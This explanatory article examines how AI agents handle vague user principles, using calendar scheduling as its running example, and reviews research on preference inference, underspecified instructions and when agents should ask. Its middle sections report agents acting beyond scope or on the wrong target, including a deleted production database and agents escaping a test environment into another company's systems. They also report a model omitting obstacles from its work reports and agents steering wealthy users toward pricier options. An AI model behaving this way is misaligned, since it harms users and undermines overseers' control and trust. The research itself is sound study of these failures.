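Both documents describe what the developers are aiming for. OpenAI says that its production models don't yet fully match the Model Spec, which it usually writes up to three months ahead of current behaviour.

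### Working out what she meant from what she did

An agent that can read a user's calendar has better evidence than the habits of the average person. Suppose the user accepted 6 of the last 8 evening calls that clients proposed. What should the agent conclude about "respect my work-life balance"?

Bayes' rule gives a consistent way to combine such a record with the agent's earlier beliefs. The agent multiplies each reading's prior probability (how likely the reading seemed before the agent looked at the calendar) by the probability of seeing this record if that reading were true. It then divides each result by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Language models don't normally do this arithmetic when they handle an invitation, but it shows what a careful reasoner could infer from the evidence.

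Suppose the agent starts with probabilities of 0.5 for "evenings off", 0.2 for "weekly cap" and 0.3 for "family first". It also has to estimate the probability that she would accept an evening call under each reading, say 0.2 if she wants her evenings off, 0.6 if she has a weekly cap and 0.7 if she only protects family commitments. If she accepts each call with probability *a*, independently of the others, the probability of six acceptances and two refusals is proportional to *a*⁶ × (1 − *a*)².

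| Reading | Prior | *a* | *a*⁶ × (1 − *a*)² | Prior × previous column | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenings off | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.000041 | 0.000020 | 0.004 |
| Weekly cap | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.007465 | 0.001493 | 0.318 |
| Family first | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.010588 | 0.003177 | 0.677 |

"Evenings off" was initially the most likely reading, but its probability is now about 1 in 230. Based on these numbers, the agent should accept the Thursday call without deliberating further.

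But almost all of that confidence comes from the 0.2. It assumes that a consultant who wants free evenings mostly has them, and such a person would have had little reason to write the principle. Perhaps she wrote it because she keeps saying yes to evening calls and wishes she didn't. In that case she might accept with probability 0.6 even though "evenings off" is exactly what she means. The other estimates stay as they were:

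| Reading | Prior | She keeps her own rule (*a* = 0.2) | She breaks her own rule (*a* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenings off | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.44 |
| Weekly cap | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Family first | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

Now "evenings off" falls only from 0.5 to 0.44 and remains the most likely reading. It predicts the same behaviour as "weekly cap", so the eight calls can't distinguish the two. A longer record would barely help, since "evenings off" would still have a probability of 0.38 if she had accepted 12 of 16 calls.

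The difference is large enough to reverse the decision. Suppose that she loses 60 minutes of her evening if the agent wrongly accepts a call, and 20 minutes to apologies and rebooking if it wrongly declines one. If the probability of "evenings off" is 0.44, the expected loss is 0.44 × 60 = 26 minutes from accepting and 0.56 × 20 = 11 minutes from declining, so the agent should decline. If the probability is 0.004, the expected loss is about 14 seconds from accepting and nearly 20 minutes from declining, so the agent should accept. The two losses are equal when the probability is 0.25.

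In practice the agent won't know whether she breaks her own rule. If it assumes a 10% chance that she would break a rule of "evenings off", the probability that she meant "evenings off" comes to about 8%, which is still low but 18 times higher than before. If it assumes a chance of about 41%, that probability reaches 25%, and declining becomes the better choice. The decision therefore depends on a guess about why she wrote the sentence, which the agent can't learn from her calendar.

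A user's past behaviour is weak evidence about a value she adopted to change that behaviour. Someone who tells her agent to help her spend less has probably been overspending, and an agent that inferred her preferences from her bank statements would help her keep overspending. Other people write a principle to protect a habit they already have, perhaps because a demanding new client is about to arrive, and their past behaviour is a good guide. The agent needs to distinguish these cases, and a note giving the user's reason would help more than another year of calendar entries.

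Evening calls she accepted before she wrote the principle may be what she wanted to stop. But if she wrote it in January and has since overruled the agent to accept six evening calls, the agent has much better grounds to think she meant something else or has changed her mind.

### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report, from *revealed preferences*, which an observer infers from their choices. There is good evidence that choices about meetings are a poor guide to what people want, although economists often trust choices more than statements because choosing means giving something up.

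For *Rhythm of Work* (2023), Sun, Mok and colleagues interviewed eight employees of a large multinational organisation about their ideal week, surveyed 165, and analysed records of 6.9 million meetings that 211,000 of its workers had scheduled. Of the survey respondents, 101 let the researchers compare their answers with their calendars.

They found two kinds of meeting preference. Some were for certain hours or days, and people broadly agreed on these: they would rather not meet at the very beginning or end of a period. Others were about how meetings are arranged relative to each other, such as whether to bunch them together or spread them out, and these varied much more from person to person. Commutes, the number of meetings and the nature of people's work all influenced when they wanted to meet.

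This is awkward for a default based on the average, reasonable person. Such a default should work tolerably for "not too late in the day" but badly for questions like whether four calls in a row make a good or terrible afternoon. A consultant, for example, may well consider both late work and consecutive calls compatible with balance.

Actual calendars rarely matched the hours and days that people said they preferred. The match was better in some circumstances, such as when workers organised the meeting themselves. This suggests that the mismatch arises because most meetings involve several people, and an invitee has to choose between attending at a bad time and not attending. Her acceptance shows that she preferred the meeting to missing it, but it doesn't show that she likes meeting at that hour.

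For the consultant's agent, this is a separate reason to doubt that the six accepted calls reflect what she wants. She may have perfect self-discipline and still say yes at 18:30 because she depends on the client for income. The agent could partly account for this by giving more weight to meetings she set up herself. If she accepts evening calls but never proposes them, that pattern supports "evenings off" even though she accepts 75% of them.

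Sun and colleagues also discuss earlier research on the "triple peak day", in which some remote and hybrid workers have a third burst of activity after normal office hours. It is unclear whether they experience this as freedom to arrange their day or as work taking up family time, and the activity logs would look the same either way.

The study covers one company and mostly measures when people meet, which is only part of work-life balance. It doesn't test whether people would be happier if an agent enforced their stated preferences. Someone who tells a researcher that she dislikes late meetings might still be annoyed if software declined one. Sun and colleagues note that users of scheduling systems may not be fully aware of their preferences, may be unable to express them, or may not bother to enter them if the process is tedious.

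### Learning from a year of decisions

Before language models, software tried to learn people's scheduling preferences from both their past decisions and what they said they wanted. The systems that Sun and colleagues review include Calendar Apprentice, which learned rules for predicting the day, time and place of a meeting, and PTIME, which asked users to rank the importance of statements such as "avoid rescheduling". Language models can, in principle, use both kinds of evidence, since they can read a stated principle and a year of past decisions in the same context window.

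*PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents learn from a user's decisions alone. Its benchmark, CalConflictBench, simulates workers such as a chief executive, a software engineer and a doctoral student. The researchers interviewed people in comparable jobs and examined real calendars, then gave each simulated worker a year of regular meetings and a set of "priority principles" about matters such as deadlines and leadership duties. They added clashing events to each calendar and used the principles to decide which event the worker would attend.

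In each round, the agent receives several overlapping events, the organisation chart and a record of earlier rounds, but never the principles. It must accept exactly one event and decline the rest, and it gets feedback before the next round. The main test used ten simulated workers with 104 decisions each, five events per round and a record of the last 20 rounds.

GPT-5 and Qwen3-30B-Think, the best models in the test, were wrong 35% of the time over the full year. Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong 38% of the time, and the small LLaMA-3.1-8B 65%. Picking at random would be wrong 80% of the time, so the stronger models had a fair general idea of which meetings matter to a chief executive or a student.

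They were much worse at learning about the particular person, and improved little over the year. Li and colleagues compared each model's error rate in the first quarter of the year with its rate in the last. GPT-5's error rate fell by 9% in relative terms, and the largest drop for any model was 16%. Several models got worse. An agent with an added memory made 16% more errors at the end of the year than at the beginning, and in tests with Qwen3-8B, showing the model more past rounds didn't reliably help.

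Li and colleagues' method, PEARL, gives the agent a small external notebook called the Strategy Hub. It is empty at the start of the year and has a fixed size, so the agent can't store everything. Each entry describes in ordinary language something the agent has inferred about the user, such as which attendees or topics take priority. In every round, the agent can read and revise the entries before it decides. This separates working out what the user cares about from applying it, whereas a model reading a long list of past meetings has to do both at once.

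Li and colleagues then trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score rewarded correct decisions, good rankings of the competing events and sensible use of the notebook. It gave more weight to inferring preferences early in the simulated year, and more to making decisions consistent with them later in the year.

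In the reported results, PEARL's errors fell by 76% between the first and last quarters of the year, and its average error rate was 55% lower than the strongest competitor's. If that competitor is one of the models that erred 35% of the time, PEARL was wrong in about 16% of decisions. A user could also read and correct an entry in the notebook, which she can't do with a preference stored in a model's weights.

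The result deserves some caution because the same software generated both the training and test data, so PEARL may partly have learned what kinds of priorities that software gives people. The untrained models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may learn better without special training. The agent also could not propose another time, as a human assistant would for many clashes.

For a principle like the consultant's, the biggest limitation is that the simulated workers' correct decisions follow from their principles by construction. None of them accepts a meeting out of fear of a client or has resolved to stop doing what she did last month, so their past decisions are an excellent guide to their values, and an agent does well to follow them. If an agent trained this way saw that the consultant had accepted six of eight evening calls, it would probably write in its notebook that she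 is happy to take calls in the evening.

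## What do agents do when an instruction leaves room for guessing?

In the PEARL tests, the agent got feedback on each decision before it made the next one, but the consultant's agent may never find out whether it guessed correctly. When her instruction doesn't settle how to answer the Thursday invitation, the agent can guess, ask her, or leave the client without an answer. Researchers have measured how often agents do each of these, mostly in software work and web research, where it is easier to establish what the person wanted.

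### Deleting "the old one"

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a benchmark built from 69 families of tasks in DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. One family asks the agent to delete old branches (parallel versions of a program's code), another to silence an alert, and another to undo a release. Each family draws on a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documented behaviour. The paper cites the PocketOS incident, in which an agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted a company's live database.

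Each family has one correct action. The researchers kept that action and the agent's surroundings the same and changed only the wording of the request. They used four levels of clarity for the action, starting with a full statement of it. They used another four for the object, from naming a unique object to phrases such as "the old one" that fit several candidates. The request also places the action either on a contained system or on a shared or production system (one that real customers use), where a mistake spreads to other people and nobody can undo it. Ji and colleagues call this the blast radius. These choices give 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each request, or 2,208 prompts across the 69 families.

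A program scores each run by comparing the files, command logs and simulated services before and after the run, using lists of what the agent should have changed and what it should have left alone. A run counts as a "safe success" only if the agent did the right thing and nothing more. Otherwise, the agent may have acted on the wrong target, gone beyond the necessary scope, or both. For example, an agent goes beyond the scope if its command deletes the correct branch and three others. This method always gives the same run the same score, and an agent can't improve its score by describing its work favourably.

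A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that runs the commands the model proposes. Ji and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode, an open harness. They also tested Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and Codex-5.1-mini in OpenAI's Codex. They turned off human approval of commands in every run.

| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Crossed a boundary | Crossed a boundary, as share of runs with action | Asked the user |
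|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

The paper's main finding is that agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. The abstract applies this range to all runs, but the results show that it covers only the runs in which the agent acted. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, for example, acted in 48.4% of runs and crossed a boundary in 27.0%, and 27.0 / 48.4 = 55.8%. Of all scored runs, agents crossed a boundary in 27.0% to 46.3%. (The paper also prints a rate for runs in which the agent achieved nothing and damaged nothing, but those figures don't fit the rest. For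 OpenCode with Haiku 4.5 it is 69.2%, which adds up to 117% with the runs in which the agent acted.)

The models differed much more in how often they acted than in how well. DeepSeek-v4 completed the most tasks correctly and also crossed the most boundaries. Per 100 runs, it had 15.4 more safe successes and 19.3 more violations than Claude Code running Haiku 4.5. A test that only checked whether the agent acted would have ranked DeepSeek-v4 far ahead.

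### Why an unclear target did the most harm

The next table combines the five configurations and compares the clearest wording with the least clear. The last three columns cover only runs where the agent acted, and their percentages can add up to more than 100 because one action can both hit the wrong target and go too far. DeepSeek-v4 is weighted somewhat more heavily than the others in these averages.

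| Wording of the request | Acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Beyond scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target named exactly | 70.9% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target least certain | 59.5% | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Intent clearest | 72.3% | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Intent least clear | 58.5% | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Contained system | 65.5% | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Shared or production system | 64.0% | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

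Agents acted slightly less often when the target was vague, but they were far more likely to be wrong when they did. When the request named the target exactly, they acted in about 71 of every 100 runs and got about 48 of those right. With the vaguest target, they acted in about 60 of every 100 and got only about 5 right.

Ji and colleagues explain that an agent can often work out what the user wants from a loosely worded instruction if it knows which object they mean. There are few sensible things to do to an old branch with a unique name. But if four branches are old, the agent can't tell from its surroundings which one the user meant. In the logs, agents picked a plausible candidate and acted on it without checking.

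The same thing could happen with a calendar. If the consultant writes "do something about the Thursday call" and there is only one, her agent has a fair chance of doing something she can accept. If she writes "cancel the late call" in a week with three of them, the agent can understand her intention and still cancel the wrong one. "Respect my work-life balance" specifies neither an action nor an object, so it resembles the bottom level of both scales, though UnderSpecBench contains no instruction quite so general.

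Even when the target was named exactly, agents went beyond the scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted. Naming the target helps a great deal, but it leaves open how much the agent may do to that target or to the things around it.

Agents also went beyond the scope more often when the task involved settings that many things share, such as rules for directing traffic between servers. In the two groups of tasks with such settings, they did so in 59.8% and 77.2% of runs. In the other seven groups, where the correct action changes one definite thing, such as a ticket or a file, the rates were between 14.4% and 37.6%. Ji and colleagues treat the 77.2% figure as a trend because they consider the number of tasks behind it too small for a precise estimate.

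Declining one call changes a single calendar entry, whereas changing a consultant's working hours in the settings affects every colleague who tries to book her. An agent given a specific task usually needs to change only the entry, but one given a standing principle such as "respect my work-life balance" has a reason to change the settings, because the principle covers all her meetings.

### Why signs of danger barely restrained the agents

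The agents acted almost as often when a request concerned a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it concerned a contained one (65.5%), whereas a careful person slows down before deleting something that customers rely on. Refusals rose from 0.5% of runs for contained systems to 1.0% for shared or production ones.

Ji and colleagues suggest that agents react to missing information rather than to the damage a mistake could do. If the target is unclear, the agent can look for the missing fact. The word "production" doesn't point to a missing fact, so it doesn't prompt a question or change the agent's plan. They also suspect that training contributes, since rewarding a model for completing tasks favours acting over waiting. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, because it compares finished products without varying their training.

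Some of this lack of response to danger may be reasonable. An agent that receives a complete, unambiguous request to delete something in production ought to delete it, and the averages include such requests. The two versions also differed only in wording, so an agent that inspected its environment first would presumably have found no additional risk. And the test used only two levels of danger, compared with four levels of intent and target. Still, all five configurations showed almost no response. A user who writes "be careful, this client matters" shouldn't expect the warning alone to make an agent check with her.

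### What agents did instead of acting

When an agent didn't act, an LLM judge read its final message and classified the run. To check the judge, a person labelled 100 of these messages without seeing the judge's labels, and the two agreed on 85. Agents explicitly refused in at most 2.5% of runs for any configuration. In the other runs without action, they either asked a question or stopped after some analysis, a plan or a trial run without asking anything.

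Haiku 4.5 often asked the user questions in both harnesses, while DeepSeek-v4 hardly ever did. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that a built-in tool for asking the user explains the difference, and they recommend harnesses that have one.

Codex-5.1-mini asked more questions in one harness than in the other, but it crossed a boundary about equally often in both (32.6% of all runs where it asked more, 32.2% where it asked less). Its rate of safe successes was lower where it asked more, at 15.5% compared with 25.3%. This doesn't show that asking is useless, because the harnesses differ in other ways and nobody answered the questions. But a high rate of asking doesn't by itself show that an agent asks at the right moments.

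Agents asked for clarification more often as the target became less certain, but vaguer intent had a less steady effect. From the clearest level of intent to the vaguest, Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked in 30.2%, 33.9%, 63.1% and 49.6% of runs. Ji and colleagues think the difference arises because an agent that sees four old branches can ask which one the user means, while a very vague intention gives it nothing definite to ask about.

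If they are right, the consultant's agent may not ask what she means by "work-life balance", because it may think of only one reading. It can easily ask which of three calls to cancel. But to ask a useful question about her work-life balance, it first has to notice that the phrase has several readings and that they lead to different decisions about Thursday.

### Good answers to a different question

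When an agent guesses while writing a report, the user may not notice, whereas deleting the wrong branch leaves evidence. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* with deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long answers with citations.

They first looked at what people leave out of their questions. Three junior researchers used such an agent for two weeks and rephrased their questions until they were satisfied with the answers. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. The missing information was the scope of the question (such as a period or a population) in 45% of those 176 cases, a technical term in 37% and a preference about the answer in 33%. Some questions lacked more than one of these. Three people are a small sample, but their questions provided a realistic model for the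 next step of the study.

Wen and colleagues then had a language model remove the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks, and they checked the resulting 1,922 vaguer questions by hand. Three agents answered both the complete and the vaguer versions: DR Tulu-8B and Tongyi-DR, which are small models trained for research, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with search tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded each response by how well it answered the complete question.

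Another model sorted the responses to the vaguer questions by whether the agent asked the user for clarification, stated an assumption and carried on, or answered without any sign of noticing the missing details. On 192 responses that people had also labelled, this model agreed with them almost completely. The table covers questions that had lost every removable detail and gives ranges across the three benchmarks.

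| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness | Fall in answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% | 35.5–62.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% | 25.8–64.8% |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% | 40.0–60.2% |

Most agents almost never asked for clarification. GPT-5.4 asked more often than the others, but mainly when the question was missing nearly all its details. When only the scope was missing, GPT-5.4 asked in at most 1.7% of cases.

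One question concerned a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. DR Tulu-8B's answer to the full question scored 0.83. Without the mention of surgery, the agent wrote a competent report, but mostly about patients with bleeding in the lungs, and it scored 0.42.

The share of citations that supported the agents' claims didn't change significantly when questions became vaguer, so citations wouldn't have alerted a user to the guessing. But the agents' searches used fewer words from the question and more words that appeared neither there nor in the agents' earlier searches and results. Wen and colleagues infer that the agents filled the gap with what they had learned in training. The agents also found more new documents, but didn't make greater use of them in later searches.

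Scores were bound to fall somewhat, because the agents were graded against details the researchers had removed. An agent that gave a sensible general answer lost marks for missing a restriction it had never been told about. The awareness figures are more informative, because an agent can notice that a question about "a fungus" might concern many species.

In three of the four kinds of vaguer question, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that didn't notice the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice a gap mainly when it is large, which would mean the two groups of questions weren't equally hard. The score also leaves out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can read it and object. That benefit depends on when the user reads it. If "I assumed you meant adults" at the top of a report is wrong, the reader can ask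 for a second search, but "I assumed you don't mind evening calls" is of little use to the consultant if she reads it after the client has received a confirmation.

Removing a preference did less damage than removing scope or a technical term, and the difference was often too small to be statistically significant. The preferences removed were matters such as the format of the answer or which criteria to compare. The finding may not apply to instructions about values such as the consultant's, where the whole instruction is a preference.

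### When the agent fills the gap with what it knows about the user

A coding agent that doesn't know which branch to delete guesses from the files around it. A personal agent can also guess from its user's emails and profile. OpenAI's Model Spec encourages models to use such context. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay et al., 2026) tested whether this context can also work against the user.

The study used 32 fictional users, all called Alex, one for each combination of five two-level traits: finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. For every user, an agent chose five options from the same list of 200 flights from Denver to Chicago, 200 health insurance plans or 200 doctoral programmes in computer science. The requests didn't mention income. Depending on the condition, the agent could look up the user's profile, read some or all of ten emails, or learn nothing about the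 user. The study included about 325,000 trials with 13 models.

The researchers measured the average price of the options an agent recommended to the 16 wealthy users, minus the average for the 16 poorer ones. These are the gaps when the agent could look up the full profile, averaged over several kinds of request:

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
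| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $141 | $158 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5-mini | $74 | $124 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $145 | No reliable figure |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $112 | No reliable figure |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $138 | $195 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 |

The two figures are missing because the models too often invented plans that weren't on the list. Priyanshu and colleagues found that eight models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every area with reliable results. Compared with an agent given no information about the user, agents with that information recommended flights that cost an average of $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poorer ones.

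A gap like this doesn't prove disloyalty. If someone with a high income says "find me a flight", she may well want a comfortable seat, and a good human assistant might guess the same. The researchers concede this. They also describe the agents' instructions inconsistently. In the introduction, they say they prompted the agents to act in the user's best interest, but in the limitations they describe a neutral system prompt. Requests in which the user stated her aim provide stronger evidence.

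When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, a gap of $208. The agent replaced the user's goal with another. It seldom mentioned weighing price against anything else, so a wealthy user would have had to search for flights herself to discover the difference. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. Even $20 is hard to justify, because the cheapest flight is the same for everyone. Opus 4.8 had the largest gap overall, but it mostly complied once users had said what they wanted.

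Numeric limits worked better than words such as "cheapest". When users set a limit, such as "under $200" for a flight, the price gap nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is partly because the cheapest flight cost $91, so agents that kept to a $200 limit couldn't produce a gap of more than $109. The researchers suspect that the models also interpret "cheapest" according to what the user seems able to afford. "Respect my work-life balance" is at least as open to this kind of interpretation. An agent that had read about the consultant's high fees and recent promotion might treat a call at 18:30 as compatible with balance for someone like her.

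Blocking a profile field helped only if it was the right field. When the researchers blocked the financial field, the flight gap for all 13 models fell to between −$11 and $17. Blocking the employment field instead raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month. The agents also inferred wealth from ordinary emails. Opus 4.8's flight gap was $248 when it could read only two emails and $59 when it could read all ten. The researchers think agents opened the financial emails first and that later emails diluted the impression. A few striking messages could therefore influence the consultant's agent more than a year of ordinary ones.

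### Do newer models guess less?

The models in these studies are not the newest, and UnderSpecBench relied partly on small, cheap ones. A more capable model should be better at finding the right branch when the surroundings contain a clue, but it may not also be better at holding back. In the flight test, the gap grew with size among the GPT-5 models, from $13 for nano to $74 for mini and $107 for the full model, though it was $92 for the later GPT-5.5.

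OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a large improvement on a related problem: whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. The company built a test for this after its agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the test measures only whether a model crosses a boundary when the task is hard. UnderSpecBench measures what an agent does when the user hasn't made the boundary clear, so a model with a perfect score on OpenAI's test could still delete the wrong old branch.

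The next version did worse on this. In late September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, and Reuters relayed, that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on telling the user what work it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. Neither article gives a failure rate.

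Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. DeepSeek-v4 showed a similar pattern in UnderSpecBench, finishing more tasks but also committing more violations. If finishing more tasks tends to come with more violations, users who choose agents that get things done will also be choosing agents that overstep.

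OpenAI released a successor on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to the system card, OpenAI's published account of its safety tests, GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). For the consultant, an incomplete report could be as troublesome as a bad guess, because it would keep her from finding out that the agent had guessed.

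### Scoring an agent without an answer key

Most of these experiments depend on a known right answer. UnderSpecBench has one correct action per task, Wen and colleagues can compare against the original question, and a request for the cheapest flight can be checked against a price list. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may sometimes take a defensible action that their scoring rejects. When the instruction is a value such as "respect my work-life balance", there is usually more than one defensible action.

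Suppose a similar test used the consultant's three requests: the Thursday evening call, the Friday review after 45 hours of work, and the call during her son's school play. An agent accepts both calls and declines the review. It scores 100% if the answer key uses "weekly cap" but 33% if the key uses "evenings off" or "family first", and the consultant never said which she meant.

This makes it unsafe to apply the percentages to standing principles. Agents' tendency to act on a plausible guess probably carries over, since it appeared in both software work and research. But UnderSpecBench doesn't show that an agent would violate "respect my work-life balance" in 56% of its actions. Ji and colleagues also deferred ambiguity about time and policy to future tasks, and "no late meetings" involves both.

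The plain request "find me a flight" comes closest to the consultant's instruction, because it has no single right answer. Priyanshu and colleagues could measure how much more the agents steered wealthy users towards expensive seats, but they couldn't say whether those users were worse off. To find out, they would have had to ask real passengers what they wanted.

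## When should an agent ask instead of guessing?

The consultant's agent can message her instead of inferring everything from old calendar entries. Before answering Thursday's invitation, it could write, "A client wants a call at 18:30. Shall I accept?" If it did this for every invitation, though, she would be running her own calendar again, so the agent needs a way to tell which questions are worth her time.

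### Comparing the expected costs

Suppose this client is important, so losing the call would hurt the consultant more than losing the evening. Rate the harm to her as 10 if the agent accepts a call she wanted to decline, 30 if it declines a call she wanted to take, and 2 if she has to answer a question. Only the ratios between these numbers matter. Let *p* be the probability that she wants the agent to decline. If the right action does no harm and she always answers correctly, the expected harm is 10*p* for accepting, 30(1 − *p*) for declining and 2 for asking.

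Asking has a lower expected loss than accepting when 10*p* > 2, or *p* is above 0.2. It has a lower expected loss than declining when 30(1 − *p*) > 2, or *p* is below about 0.93. The agent should ask only when *p* lies between these values.

| *p* | Accept | Decline | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.04 | 29.88 | 2 | Accept |
| 0.44 | 4.4 | 16.8 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2 | Ask |
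| 0.95 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 2 | Decline |

The earlier inference from her eight evening calls gave two results, 0.004 and 0.44, depending on whether she keeps her own rule.

If she is with another client when the message arrives, the interruption might raise the cost of asking to 5. Asking is then better than guessing only when *p* is between 0.5 and about 0.83, so at 0.44 the agent should accept. The cost of guessing is highest at *p* = 0.75, where accepting and declining both cost 7.5, so a question that costs more than that is never worth asking, however unsure the agent is.

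This way of deciding is older than language models. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research assistant that worked with the calendar in Outlook. LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, depending on that probability and the expected benefits and drawbacks.

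Horvitz derived a threshold probability at which acting and not acting are equally good. It equals the harm of acting wrongly divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of wrongly failing to act. If "acting" means declining the Thursday call, the threshold is 30 / (30 + 10) = 0.75, as in the table. He also recommended "doing less", but correctly, when the system is uncertain. If LookOut couldn't identify the day an email referred to, it showed the user the whole week.

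### Letting the model do the calculation

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns the comparison into a procedure for language models. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then proposes a few questions with fixed answers, such as yes or no. For each possible answer, it predicts how likely that answer is, revises its probabilities as if it had received it, and works out how good its best action would then be. A question's *value of information* is the average of these results, weighted by how likely each answer is, minus the value of acting now. The model subtracts a penalty for asking and asks the question with the highest positive result. If none is positive, it acts without asking.

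For the Thursday call at *p* = 0.44, acting now has an expected loss of 4.4. A correct answer would reduce that to 0, so the value of information is 4.4. If asking causes a loss of 2, the net gain is 2.4 and the agent asks, but if it causes a loss of 5, the net gain is −0.6 and the agent accepts the call without asking.

Many systems use a simpler rule and ask whenever the model's confidence falls below some level, regardless of the stakes. But an agent that is 56% sure should ask about an important client and not about which of two identical meeting rooms to book. Dong and colleagues tested this by mixing a game of guessing animals, where a correct answer was worth 1, with medical diagnoses worth 10. They also tested flight recommendations and vague shopping requests, using models that included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in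 18 of 20 conditions.

However, the researchers supplied the payoffs and the penalty for asking a question. Nobody has told the consultant's agent that offending this client is three times as bad as losing an evening, so it would have to guess that too. It also needs reasonable probabilities. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) reports that calibrated starting probabilities are key to good decisions when exploration carries a penalty. A model is calibrated if events it assigns a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.

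The penalty for asking can also vary from question to question. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how many times an agent may interrupt the user and adds a penalty that is larger for less valuable questions. A language model scores each question's value *v*, and the added penalty is 1 − *v*/10, so a question that scores 8 adds 0.2 and one that scores 2 adds 0.8. Asking a shopper for her size can be valuable because only she knows it, but the agent can find the price on the product page. By the same reasoning, the consultant's agent shouldn't ask whether she is free on Wednesday afternoon if the school play is in her calendar.

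The timing of a question affects both how much it disrupts the user and how useful the answer is. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites experiments showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task, and others measuring how hard it is for them to recover from a badly timed one. An agent could save its questions for a quiet moment, but it needs the answer before it replies to the client.

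### Rewarding questions that reveal the goal

Another approach is to train a model to ask informative questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small clarifier model to work alongside an agent. After each tool call, the clarifier reads the result and either asks the user a question or stays silent.

During training, the researchers know the user's true goal and have it in writing. They measure how probable the clarifier finds that text before and after the user's answer:

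reward = [log P(goal | context, question, answer) − log P(goal | context)] / length of the goal

The length is the number of tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes. If the typical probability per token rises from 0.50 to 0.58, the reward is log(0.58 / 0.50), or about 0.15. Asking nothing earns 0, and a distracting question can earn a negative reward. Reinforcement learning favours the questions that earn above-average rewards. The simulated user reveals a detail only when the question is specific and relevant, because otherwise "Can you tell me more?" would earn a high reward every time.

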